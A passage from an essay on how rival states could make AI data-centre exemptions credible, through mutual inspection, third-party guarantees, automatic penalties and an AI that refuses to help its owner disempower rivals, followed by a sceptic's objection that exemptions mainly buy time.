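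Mutual exposure follows the example of Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other's nuclear sites. If American and Chinese inspectors work in each other's data centres, each government risks losing its own exempt site if it stops honouring the other's exemption. The arrangement suits rivals who are roughly level in AI development. Daley points out that a country expecting its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no incentive to accept monitoring, and that is also the country its rival fears most.

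A third-party guarantee can protect a small state, as the American alliance protects Japan. The United States could promise to defend a certified data centre in the Gulf, and a hostile neighbour would have to take that promise seriously. But no outside power could enforce a bargain between the United States and China in the same way, and each can veto any Security Council penalty.

Penalties would therefore have to be automatic. In the earlier high-stakes example, a rival expected to gain 250 from an attack and lose 50 by carrying it out. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed 200, four times its other losses. Israel faced no such penalty after bombing the Osirak reactor. Each government could deposit assets in a neutral country and forfeit them if it attacked an exempt site, but someone would first have to prove who was responsible, which is hard after a covert cyberattack.

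The LessWrong essay proposes a more unusual guarantee, an AI system that would refuse to help its owner disempower other countries. If it worked, it would address Fearon's problem directly. But a rival would have to verify that the system would refuse, and that the owner could not remove the refusal with further training or build a second system without it.

### Are exemptions mostly a cover?

A sceptic could argue that states want exemptions mainly to gain time. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that, in the standard models of war, a rising state has an interest in peace because its relative power is growing. Such a state would gladly accept inspections at a data centre while it trained researchers, improved its methods and bought more chips. Saddam's remark about an Arab bomb suggests he saw a safeguarded reactor in the same way. The Soviet Union hid germ weapons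 behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

The usual reply is that cheating is hard to hide at an inspected site. Iraq would have had to divert plutonium while French technicians were present at its reactor, and its nuclear programme became harder to monitor after Israel bombed that reactor. Refusing all exemptions would not stop a determined government from building in secret, and it would remove honest governments' reason to stay open to inspection.

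That is a good answer to the fear of cheating, but a developer that wants to gain time can obey every rule while its permitted systems improve. The sceptic's objection is therefore strongest against permanent exemptions for large sites that do AI research. It is much weaker against exempting a certified cluster of 1,000 chips that runs a hospital's models, since the cluster would need decades to match the largest training run of 2025 using that year's methods.
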